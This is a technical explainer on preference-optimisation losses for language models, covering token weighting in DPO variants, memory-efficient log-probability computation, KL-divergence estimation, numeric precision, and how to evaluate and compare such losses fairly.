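Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their partition functions do not cancel, and call the loss an approximation. That is true of the problem they solve, which considers one token's reward at a time. But a weighted loss can be exact if it takes the value of later tokens into account. Let the price of drift be $\beta(h)$, a positive number fixed in advance for each prefix. The best policy then satisfies

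$$\beta(h_k) \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid h_k)} = r_k + U(h_{k+1}) - U(h_k)$$

where $U$ now includes the new penalty. The intermediate values cancel within each response, as they do in DPO, and $U(x)$ cancels between the two. A loss can therefore give tokens different weights without any leftover partition functions, provided that each weight depends only on the prefix.

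Zhu and colleagues' D²PO meets this condition because its weights shrink by a fixed factor with each position. Dividing by the response's length does not, because the prefix doesn't determine the final length. TGDPO's weights depend on the chosen token and on whether the response won, so the two responses can have different weights even at the first position, where their prefixes are identical. Se-DPO's credits depend on the chosen token, the other tokens in the response and the current state of the policy. Weights based only on the reference model's entropy, without averaging over the response, would be exact.

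Sparse token masks are an extreme form of weighting. Zhao and colleagues list SparsePO, which learns such masks during training, among the methods that need no extra model. A weight of exactly zero removes a token's log-ratio from the comparison, so that term no longer trains the token. A zero weight also breaks the condition that the penalty on drift be positive.

| Loss | Relation to the sequence-level RLHF objective |
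|---|---|
| DPO | Optimises it exactly |
| DPO with fixed weights for each prefix | Optimises a version with a different KL penalty exactly |
| TDPO, first version | Replaces it with a one-step objective, which it optimises exactly |
| TDPO, second version | Modifies the TDPO loss, with no derived optimum |
| TBPO | Approximates TDPO's objective, with estimated state weights and copied labels |
| TGDPO | Approximates a token-by-token objective, without its partition functions |
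| Se-DPO | Approximates an objective with token-specific penalties, using learned credits |

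## Compute the vocabulary-sized sums that remain

Whether a loss compares whole responses or single tokens, it needs the log-probability of each token in them, and every log-probability contains a sum over the vocabulary:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k) = z_{y_k} - \log \sum_{v=1}^{V} e^{z_v}$$

The sum is quick to compute, but its terms take up a lot of memory during training because all the positions of each response are processed together. When a model generates text, it needs the logits for only one position of each response at a time.

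A batch of 8 preference pairs contains 16 responses. With 4,096 tokens per response and a vocabulary of V = 128,256, the batch has 65,536 positions and 8.4 billion logits, which take 33.6 GB at 32 bits each. The gradient with respect to the logits takes another 33.6 GB, and so do the reference model's logits. Together, these three tables exceed the 80 GB of memory on a large graphics processor (GPU). The hidden embeddings used to compute the logits would take only 0.54 GB if each contains 4,096 16-bit numbers.

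In *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models*, Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) calculated that this table takes 40% of training memory for Phi 3.5 Mini (vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens), 65% for Llama 3 8B and 89% for Gemma 2 2B (about 256,000 tokens).

### Processing tokens in chunks

The loss needs only one number per position, so a program can compute the table in pieces. With chunks of 1,024 positions, it works as follows:

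1. Multiply the chunk's hidden embeddings by the output matrix. The resulting logits take 0.53 GB.
2. Compute the log of the sum of exponentials at each position and subtract it from the logit of the token in the response.
3. Keep the 1,024 log-probabilities and delete the logits.
4. For the gradient, take 1 minus the probability for the token in the response, and minus the probability for every other token. Multiply by the weight that the loss gives to this log-probability, pass the result back to the hidden embeddings and the output matrix, and delete it.

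The result is the same as before, apart from rounding. Smaller chunks save more memory but take longer.

Step 4 causes a problem for preference losses. In DPO, every token in the pair has a weight of size $\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which depends on the total log-probabilities of both responses. The program therefore cannot finish the gradient for the first chunk until it has processed the last one. AgileRL's *Memory-efficient log-probabilities*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, describes the same problem for other objectives that pool a whole sequence, for which the library's chunked code has to store the logits of a complete sequence. For DPO, holding the logits of one complete pair at a time would take 4.2 GB in the example.

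A program can avoid this by going through the chunks twice. On the first pass, it computes only the log-probabilities. It then calculates the weight and recomputes the logits on the second pass to get the gradient. This repeats the multiplication by the output matrix, but the memory for logits no longer depends on the length of the responses.

### Fusing the output layer with the loss

Cut Cross-Entropy (CCE), by Wijmans and colleagues, also makes two passes but never writes the logits to the GPU's main memory. It divides the vocabulary as well as the positions into blocks small enough to fit in the fast on-chip memory. It reduces each block of logits to its contribution to the sum as soon as the block is computed.

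*From Projection to Prediction* (2025) describes a way to do this with two running numbers per position. One is the largest logit so far, $m$, and the other is the sum of exponentials relative to it, $s$. When a new block arrives, $m'$ is the larger of $m$ and the block's largest logit, and

$$s' = s\, e^{m - m'} + \sum_{v \in \text{block}} e^{z_v - m'}$$

The four logits in the first toy model were 3, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the program reads 0 and −1 first, so $m = 0$ and $s = 1 + e^{-1} = 1.368$. After it reads 3 and 1, $m' = 3$ and $s' = 1.368\, e^{-3} + 1 + e^{-2} = 1.203$. The log of the full sum is $3 + \log 1.203 = 3.185$, which gives "Yes" a log-probability of −0.185 and a probability of 0.83, as before. Subtracting the largest logit keeps the exponentials from overflowing.

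On the second pass, CCE recomputes each block and uses the saved log-sum to turn logits into probabilities. It skips the gradient for any block whose probabilities are all below $2^{-12}$, or about 0.00024. In the models that Wijmans and colleagues tested, the probability usually fell below this threshold by about the 50th most likely token, so CCE skips the gradient for most blocks.

They measured several implementations on 8,192 tokens with the output layer of Gemma 2 2B and V = 256,000:

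| Implementation | Memory for loss and gradient (MB) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PyTorch | 28,000 | 208 |
| PyTorch with automatic compilation | 16,000 | 143 |
| Torch Tune, 8 chunks | 9,631 | 169 |
| Liger Kernel | 1,474 | 304 |
| CCE | 1,164 | 145 |
| CCE without skipping blocks | 1,162 | 357 |

The gradients themselves take 1,161 MB, mostly for the output matrix, and any method has to store them. CCE therefore adds almost nothing.

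Skipping blocks is the only deliberate approximation in CCE, and it affects the gradient but not the loss. When Wijmans and colleagues fine-tuned four models, the loss curves with CCE and ordinary PyTorch were indistinguishable. In pretraining, where a model learns from large amounts of general text, skipping did harm because rare tokens received no gradient. A version that keeps the full gradient for the output matrix and adds numbers more carefully fixed this, using 2,326 MB of memory and taking 313 ms. These tests used ordinary next-token training. In a preference loss, pushing a rejected token down pushes every alternative up in proportion to its probability. CCE drops this push only for blocks of very unlikely alternatives, so the harm should be small, as it was in fine-tuning.

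CCE has separate passes, so a developer can apply any function to the log-probabilities between them, including the DPO loss. Liger Kernel, an open-source collection of GPU programs from LinkedIn, computes the loss and its gradient together, so each loss needs its own program. The project page lists versions for DPO, ORPO and SimPO, among others, with memory savings of up to 80%. *Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the collection as a whole uses 60% less memory and trains models 20% faster, on average, than the implementations from Hugging Face, a widely used model library.

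These methods are still in use. *Cut Binary Cross Entropy* (2026) lists CCE, Liger Kernel and Tokamax (a version for Google's TPU chips) as the existing options for exact training with a large vocabulary. But a loss that uses more than one logit per position requires new code. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) needed its own code because label smoothing, which gives every token a small share of the target probability, uses all V logits.

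TDPO's loss has the same requirement, since it contains a KL divergence at every prefix. For the divergence of the policy from the reference model, let $z'_v$ be the reference model's logits. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sum_v e^{z_v} (z_v - z'_v)}{\sum_v e^{z_v}} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v} + \log \sum_v e^{z'_v}$$

Each sum can be computed one block of the vocabulary at a time. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) computes the exact divergence this way, without storing either table.

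### Storing the reference model's values

Because the reference model and the responses in a fixed dataset don't change, a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training. DPO needs only one number per response, so 60,000 pairs take about half a megabyte. The reference model then doesn't have to be in memory during training, which saves 16 GB for a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters.

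This does not help with responses that the policy writes during training. It is also impractical for a loss that uses the reference model's whole next-token distribution, because storing all the distributions for 60,000 pairs, with 4,096 tokens per response, would take about 250 terabytes.

### Sampled softmax

Before these exact methods existed, researchers saved computation by summing over only some of the tokens. In *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), Jean, Cho and colleagues used importance sampling so that the computation needed to train a translation model did not grow with its vocabulary. Their models matched or outperformed ones with small vocabularies. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), one of the winning English–German systems in a 2015 competition used this technique.

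The estimated sum always includes the token whose probability the loss uses, so the error depends on how likely that token is. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 128,255 share the remaining 0.1 about evenly. The program samples 1,000 alternatives uniformly and scales up their total. The estimated sum is about right if the loss uses the likely token's probability. If the loss uses an unlikely token's probability, the sample misses the likely token more than 99% of the time, and the estimated sum is then about a tenth of the true one. This makes the unlikely token's estimated probability about ten times too high and its log-probability about 2.3 too high.

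Supervised fine-tuning mostly needs the probabilities of likely tokens. A preference loss also has to score rejected responses, and training makes the tokens in those responses less and less likely. Overestimating their probabilities makes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses look too small. The gradient is also wrong. When the loss lowers the rejected token's probability, most of that probability should move to the token with probability 0.9, but if the sample misses that token, the update raises 1,000 poor alternatives instead.

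Sampling likely tokens more often reduces the error in an estimate of the sum, as with importance sampling over whole responses. But at current vocabulary sizes, CCE computes the exact sum with so little memory that there is hardly any reason to estimate it.

### Keeping only the top k tokens

Another approximation keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. Finding them normally requires all V logits, which limits the computation saved. The approximation is mainly useful for storing the distributions of a fixed model. With $k = 50$ and 8 bytes per token-value pair, storage falls from 250 TB to about 200 GB.

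If the top 50 tokens have 99% of the probability and the program rescales them to add up to 1, each token's log-probability rises by about 0.01, which adds up to about 10 over 1,000 tokens. Some of this error cancels when the loss subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's, but the probability outside the top 50 can differ between the two responses. Tokens outside the top 50 cause a worse problem, because they get a probability of zero and therefore a log-probability of minus infinity. Rejected responses are likely to contain such tokens. The remedy is to store the exact log-probability of every token in the response, which adds one number per position.

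*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) compares truncation with drawing, say, 50 tokens at random from the stored model's distribution and giving each draw a weight of 1/50. The stored distribution is then right on average, even for unlikely tokens. This works for a divergence like TDPO's, whose gradient is an average over the reference model's tokens, but not for the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the reference probability for tokens that the policy favours, and most tokens would have a stored probability of zero.

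### Estimating the sequence-level KL divergence

Exact sums over the vocabulary at each prefix also help to estimate the KL penalty over whole responses. Amini and colleagues replace the sampled tokens' log-ratios with these sums.

This example uses a single prefix with three possible next tokens. The last column adds a correction that John Schulman proposed, the reference probability divided by the policy's probability, minus 1. The correction averages zero under the policy and keeps the estimate from being negative.

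| Next token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Log-ratio with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.051 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | 0.095 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.391 | 0.076 |

The true divergence is 0.085. No single log-ratio is close to it, and the log-ratios' standard deviation is more than four times the divergence. Computing the average over all three tokens removes this noise. If a response had 500 prefixes like this one, the true total would be 42.6. The exact sums would give that total every time, while estimates from the log-ratios of one sampled response would average the same total with a standard deviation of 8.7. In real text the prefixes differ between samples, so some noise remains even with exact sums.

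Truncation would distort this example badly. Using only tokens a and b gives 0.154 without rescaling their probabilities and 0.054 with it.

Exact sums never increase the variance at a single position, but they can increase the variance of the total over a whole response, although Amini and colleagues present a proof that they never do. Suppose the policy writes either "a" or "bc", each half the time, while the reference model gives these responses a probability of 0.25 each and writes "bd" otherwise. The log-ratio of the whole response is then always $\log 2 = 0.693$, so it has no variance. The exact sums give 0.144 for "a" and 1.242 for "bc". Their average is right, but they vary because they discard the first token's log-ratio, which had exactly offset the difference at the second position. The proof fails in such cases because it treats tokens drawn separately for each position as if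 they formed a single response.

Such offsetting seems rare in practice. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated its divergence from the original model, which averaged 6.76. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for log-ratios and 0.11 for exact sums. Log-ratios would need about twice as many samples to match exact sums. Schulman's correction was much worse, with an estimate of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54, because some sampled reviews were far more likely under the original model, which made the correction very large. In RLHF training, exact sums also made results more consistent between runs and produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

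### The gradient of the estimate

Differentiating a good estimate of the KL divergence can give the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects. If software differentiates the sampled log-ratio, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does not keep the policy close to the reference model. Differentiating Schulman's version gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped.

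The exact sum has the right gradient at each prefix, but that gradient leaves out how earlier tokens affect which prefixes occur. In the four-response model after training, the policy and the reference model agree on the first token, and their divergence at the second token is 0.193 after `a` and zero after `b`. Making `a` less likely as the first token would reduce the sequence-level divergence, whose derivative with respect to the logit of that `a` is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.193 = 0.031$. The per-prefix sums have zero gradient with respect to this logit.

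*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) uses such sums in its loss. The method (SPO) combines a pairwise loss that needs no reference model with a KL penalty over the policy's whole output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) + \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how varied the trained model's responses are. To compute the penalty, training samples a batch of responses from the policy and reuses it for several steps before sampling a new one. The paper calls the token-wise penalty a biased estimate of the sequence-level divergence, but argues that its lower variance outweighs the bias.

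With fresh samples, the value of the penalty is unbiased, since the divergences at the prefixes add up to the right total on average. Its gradient is biased because it ignores how changing the policy affects later prefixes, and reusing samples from an older policy also introduces bias. Amini and colleagues correct for both by multiplying each response's sum by the current policy's probability for the response divided by the older policy's, and differentiating this ratio as well. Immediately after sampling, the ratio is 1, but its gradient supplies the missing term. For long responses, the ratio soon varies widely.

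SPO's experiments give little evidence of how much the bias matters. Llama 2 7B trained with SPO beat the fine-tuned model 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for DPO. In a test of the penalty alone, a simpler version of SPO reached 60.8% with prefixes from the policy's own responses and 59.7% with prefixes from the dataset. That gain is small given the computation needed to generate responses, which is the method's main limitation according to the paper.

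More direct evidence comes from distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match the predictions it makes when shown a worked example. Exact sums at each prefix gave the most stable training and the best results, and adding the missing term brought no measurable gain. Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into one with 8 billion and found that the complete gradient reduced the sequence-level divergence faster. But they compared it with sampled token-level estimates, not exact sums, and their two models' probabilities differed greatly at the start. When a penalty keeps the policy near its reference model, the two diverge less at later prefixes, so the missing term should matter less.

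Sampling one token per prefix may also be good enough. *KL for a KL* (2026) warns that the high variance of this method makes training unstable, but *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) repeated its distillation experiments with one extra sampled token at each position and found the same patterns as with the full vocabulary.

### Rounding in 16 bits

Training software often stores numbers in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. A logit near 20 is therefore rounded to a multiple of 0.125. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even numbers, so a response's log-probability of −329 becomes −328 or −330. With $\beta = 0.1$, this error of 1 changes the implicit reward by 0.1.

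Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities in BF16 is much worse. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has a log-probability of −0.328. Once the running total reaches −128, the next representable number is −129, so adding −0.328 rounds back to −128. The final total is −128 instead of −328. The sum therefore needs 32 bits, even if the rest of the model uses 16.

Rounding errors inside the network remain. They are identical and cancel if the policy and the reference model have the same weights and run the same code, but they can differ if the code differs. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists several causes, including the order in which a program adds numbers and where it rounds them. *Relax* (2026) compared log-probabilities for Qwen3-4B from two programs, one used for generation and the other for training. They differed by an average of 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, a 16-bit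 format with three more bits of precision than BF16.

Over 1,000 tokens, differences of 0.0122 per token would add up to about 0.5 if they were independent and to 12 if they were all in the same direction. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that with BF16 the mismatch over a whole response grew with the response's length, and that with FP16 it was about 24 times smaller. Reference log-probabilities stored in advance should therefore be computed with the same code and number format as training. Otherwise the implicit rewards can differ from zero before the policy has learned anything.

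## Check whether the approximation is good enough

An approximate loss can keep falling while the exact loss rises, and nobody can compute the exact loss on a real model. On a tiny model, a program can list every response and compute the exact loss, so testing should start there. Most coding mistakes and some biases show up within minutes.

### Enumerate a tiny model

If the vocabulary has V = 10 tokens and every response is L = 4 tokens long, there are 10,000 responses. They share only 1,111 prefixes, including the prompt, so a small transformer with random weights can process all the prefixes in one batch. A sum of 10,000 terms then gives the exact full-space loss, and automatic differentiation gives its gradient. The test should use 64-bit numbers so that rounding does not hide small errors.

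The enumeration needs checking too. With the plain log-probability as the score and $\tau = 1$, the sum must be 1 and the loss must equal the supervised fine-tuning loss. Changing one weight slightly and recomputing the loss also gives an estimate of the gradient for that weight, which should match the computed gradient. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) reports this second check for a different sequence model, with a cosine of 1.000 between the two gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Replacing only the exact sampling with an approximation lowered the cosine to 0.92, replacing only the exact scores lowered it to 0.65, and replacing both lowered it to 0.62. Most of the error therefore came from approximating the scores, which a test of only the version with both approximations would not have shown.

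The approximate loss then runs 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, with new samples each time. Three plots are useful:

1. The average error and the spread of the estimated loss against the number of samples, with a line for each temperature.
2. The cosine between the exact gradient and a single estimate, and between the exact gradient and the average of all 1,000 estimates. Noise mostly lowers the first, while bias lowers both.
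3. The exact loss while the model trains on the approximate one, together with the total probability of responses outside the training data.

A simple case shows what the first plot should look like. Suppose that at every position one token has a probability of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each. At $\tau = 0.5$ the exact sum is $0.325^4 = 0.0112$, and its logarithm is −4.50. With the model as its own proposal, the average errors are:

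| Samples | Average error in $\log \hat Z$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.21 |
| 2 | −1.37 |
| 100 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 | −0.003 |

These errors are for four tokens, so the test should also run at lengths from 1 to 5 to show how fast the errors grow with length. In this example, the target diverges from the proposal by 0.36 nats per token. Under the sample-size rule, four tokens need about 4 samples and 100 tokens need about $4 \times 10^{15}$, so a method can pass the small test and still have far too few samples on real text.

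### Measure the effective sample size

The next check uses the real model. An importance-sampling estimate is unreliable when a few samples have nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size (ESS) measures this. If $\bar w_j$ is the weight of sample $j$ divided by the total weight, then

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar w_j^2}$$

The effective sample size formula gives $n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when one sample has all the weight. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), the result is usually interpreted as the number of draws from the target itself that would give an equally precise estimate. The formula only approximates that number.

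Suppose four samples have weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The squares of the shares add up to 0.655, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1 divided by 0.655, or 1.53. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists a stricter alternative, 1 divided by the largest share, which gives 1.25. For long responses, the program should compute the shares from log-weights, because the weights themselves can round to zero.

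The same formula applies to losses such as InfoNCA if you replace the weights with the softmax shares of the negatives. If four negatives have the shares above, most of the downward push falls on one of them, and the other three add little.

A low ESS is a clear warning, but as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) cautions, a high one does not prove that the estimate is good. Suppose 99% of the proposal's responses have a weight of 1 and the other 1% have a weight of 1,000, so the true average weight is 10.99. Four samples miss the rare responses 96% of the time. When that happens, all the weights are equal, so the ESS is at its maximum of 4, but the estimate is 1. The ESS also doesn't account for similarity between samples, so four near-copies of one response can count as four separate samples.

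Repeating the estimate with more samples can expose this. A developer could take 200 prompts, estimate $\log Z$ with 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 samples, and plot the average over prompts. In the example, the estimate would rise from about 0 towards 2.4. If the curve is still rising at the sample size used in training, the loss is biased at that size. A flat curve is encouraging, but the samples could still be missing even rarer responses. The test needs about 200,000 responses, roughly as many as drawing three or four for each prompt in a dataset of 60,000 prompts. If the proposal is fixed, the test is worth repeating late in training, because the policy moves away from the proposal.

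### Track more than the loss during training

The difference between the preferred and rejected log-probabilities can improve while both fall, so a training log should record each one separately. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example from training GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Pass through the data | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Difference |
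|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The preferred responses lost 61 nats of log-probability on average, which makes a typical one about $10^{26}$ times less likely. A plot of the difference alone would hide this drop and look like steady progress. Few developers would make 1,000 passes through 100 pairs, but those who did could not have told from the loss that they should stop.

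These numbers do not measure where the lost probability went. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M it moved to outputs in which the model was already confident, while Cho and colleagues found a shift towards responses unlike the training data. To find out, a developer can sample new responses to the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint and score them under both the policy and the reference model. If the policy's average log-probability per token rises towards zero, its output is becoming less varied. If the reference model's average falls, the policy is writing text that the reference model would rarely produce. Neither average measures quality, so a person or a judge model also has to read some of the responses.

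The length of the new responses is easy to record and often changes first. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes changes in both directions at 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, DPO on a fixed dataset raised the average length from 253 to 501 tokens. In another, online DPO with the settings used for the 8-billion-parameter model cut the average length from 280 to 160 tokens, while the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ prevented the damage.

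The loss is hard to compare between runs. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so it is 0.313 both for $\beta = 0.1$ with $\Delta = 10$ and for $\beta = 0.01$ with $\Delta = 100$. Relative to the reference model, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of $e^{10}$ in the first case and $e^{100}$ in the second. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold. Plotting $\Delta$ and the KL divergence makes these differences visible.

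Kruzhilov also shows that a smaller $\beta$ does not always let the policy move further. The gradient with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so a very small $\beta$ makes the training steps small. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, Qwen3-4B ended at a KL divergence of 0.83 per token for $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 for $\beta = 0.01$, but barely moved at the smallest values of $\beta$. Optimisers such as AdamW hide part of this effect because they rescale the gradient.

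### What pairwise accuracy measures

Pairwise accuracy on held-out data is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual preference accuracy. A pair counts as correct if the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than under the reference model. This can happen even if the preferred response has not become more likely, or is still less likely than the rejected one. In the earlier underdetermination example, the policy with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 and the one with 0.02 and 0.01 both have 100% accuracy.

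Accuracy also has a ceiling below 100% when raters disagree. If $\eta$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first response, the highest possible accuracy is

$$P^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta,\, 1-\eta)\big]$$

If 73% of raters agree on every pair, no model can average more than 73% accuracy on new labels, so 72% is close to the best possible score. The lowest possible average loss is then 0.583. An untrained policy starts at 0.693, so training can reduce the held-out loss by at most 0.11.

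Wills and colleagues apply a standard bound that connects the two measures. If the loss is $\mathcal{L}$ and its lowest possible value is $\mathcal{L}^*$, then

$$P^* - P \leq \sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees only that accuracy is within 20 percentage points of the ceiling. Guaranteeing that it is within one point would require an excess loss of 0.00005. This is a worst-case bound, so actual accuracy may be much closer to the ceiling, but a small improvement in the loss guarantees little about accuracy.

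The main result of Wills and colleagues concerns preferences that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Both log-odds are 1, so under the model the log-odds of A over C must be 2, or 88%. If raters choose A over C only 73% of the time, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ instead of 0. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl and prove that, if preferences and model scores are bounded, a non-zero average squared curl keeps the DPO loss above its ideal minimum however large the network is. Accuracy can still reach its ceiling in this example, because scores that rank A above B and B above C predict every majority choice. So a loss that stops improving doesn't necessarily mean that the network is too small or that training has failed.

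The theory describes accuracy on pairs from the same source as the training pairs. It does not cover the new responses that a trained policy writes, so pairwise accuracy cannot replace judging those responses.

### Averaging over tokens or over responses

Two programs that implement the same formula can still train differently because they average the loss differently. Standard DPO averages its loss over pairs. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses standard DPO for one model and the length-normalised version for another, but length normalisation changes the loss itself, not just how it is averaged.

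When a loss has a separate term for each token, the program can average over all tokens in the batch, or first within each response and then over responses. Suppose a good response has 100 tokens and a bad one has 400. Averaging over all tokens gives the bad response 80% of the weight. Averaging within each response first gives the two responses equal weight, so each token in the short response counts four times as much as one in the long response. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, warns that averaging within responses first can favour brevity, because short correct answers get stronger updates and long wrong ones get too little penalty.

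*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares these choices in GRPO, where the policy writes several answers per problem and learns from which ones are correct. The paper's proposed method averages over the tokens of correct and incorrect answers separately, then weights each average by the number of answers in its group. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, at its peak and at the end of training.

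| Model and training data | Measure | Over responses | Over tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | Peak (%) | 34.1 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | End (%) | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | Peak (%) | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | End (%) | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Neither ordinary average is always better. Huang and colleagues found that averaging over tokens helps when answer lengths vary widely, but becomes less stable when correct and incorrect answers differ in average length. The choice of average mostly changes results by one to three points, about as much as many reported gains from new losses. A comparison of losses should therefore use the same average for each, or state that the averages differ.

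Splitting a batch to save memory can accidentally change the average. If one part has 100 tokens and the other 400, averaging over tokens within each part and then over the two parts gives each part half the weight. The program has to divide the total by the token count of the whole batch.

### Tune every method

A poor choice of settings can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst settings left the model worse than before training. They used one training seed per setting, so some of this range is noise.

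When Mahadik and colleagues changed the preference dataset, the best setting from the first dataset also became the worst of nine on the second for the two largest models. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss worked badly too. The chosen runs averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 is the worst. Evaluating each run after about 30% of training worked better, as the rankings at that point had correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings.

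Different losses need very different values of $\beta$. *Apertus 1.5* reports a search of 60 settings for standard DPO and 22 for the length-normalised version. The best standard run raised the average benchmark score by 4.1 points with $\beta = 0.05$, and the best length-normalised run raised it by 5.5 with $\beta = 25$. These values are closer than they look, because dividing by length turns 25 into 0.05 for a 500-token response. At $\beta = 0.5$ the length-normalised loss raised the score by at most 1.6 points, so a comparison at that value would have missed its advantage.

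An untuned baseline can also exaggerate a new method's lead. *LSC-DPO* (2026) adjusts DPO's training signal. When both methods start from $\beta = 0.01$, LSC-DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 22.7% and DPO's is 19.2%. At $\beta = 0.10$, the rates are 19.1% and 8.7%, so the lead grows from 3.5 to 10.4 percentage points. LSC-DPO does seem less sensitive to $\beta$, but only the first comparison uses the best value tested for DPO.

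### Match the compute and check the judge

An equal-compute comparison counts all the compute each method needs, including generating responses, scoring them with a reward model and trying out settings. The baseline for a method that samples during training should be a DPO run that uses the same number of GPU hours, perhaps by training on more data or trying more settings.

Judges tend to favour long answers, so a comparison should report raw win rates, length-controlled win rates and average answer length. A second judge is a useful check. Mahadik and colleagues used one judge from the Qwen family and one from Gemma. The two judges' rankings of the settings correlated at 0.90 or higher for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, so very small models may be poor stand-ins for larger ones when tuning for chat quality.

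### A controlled comparison of preference losses

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many losses in about 240 training runs, using the same code, data and optimiser. The largest experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on pairs of its own answers to GSM8K problems. It covered DPO and 19 alternatives, with five seeds each.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
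|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 |

After correction for 19 comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one percentage point, far less than changing the model's size.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With five seeds, and if both groups had DPO's standard deviation, an alternative would need to lead by about six points to pass the corrected test. ORPO's 4.1-point lead did not pass, but a lead that large would matter in practice.

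Changing the seed may not have changed the training runs either. Li discovered that a software fault had fixed the order of the data, and for 12 of the 20 losses, every seed ended with exactly the same training loss. The paper still gives a spread in accuracy for all 20, which is hard to explain if those runs were identical. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each, and their ranking did not change.

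Li also used one setting per loss instead of tuning each one. SimPO had $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, so the target was an average log-probability per token 5 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on a geometric average. *GAW-PO* (2026) takes $\beta = 10$ from SimPO's official code, with a target difference of 0.3, which makes them only about 1.35 times as likely. SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore be due to Li's settings.

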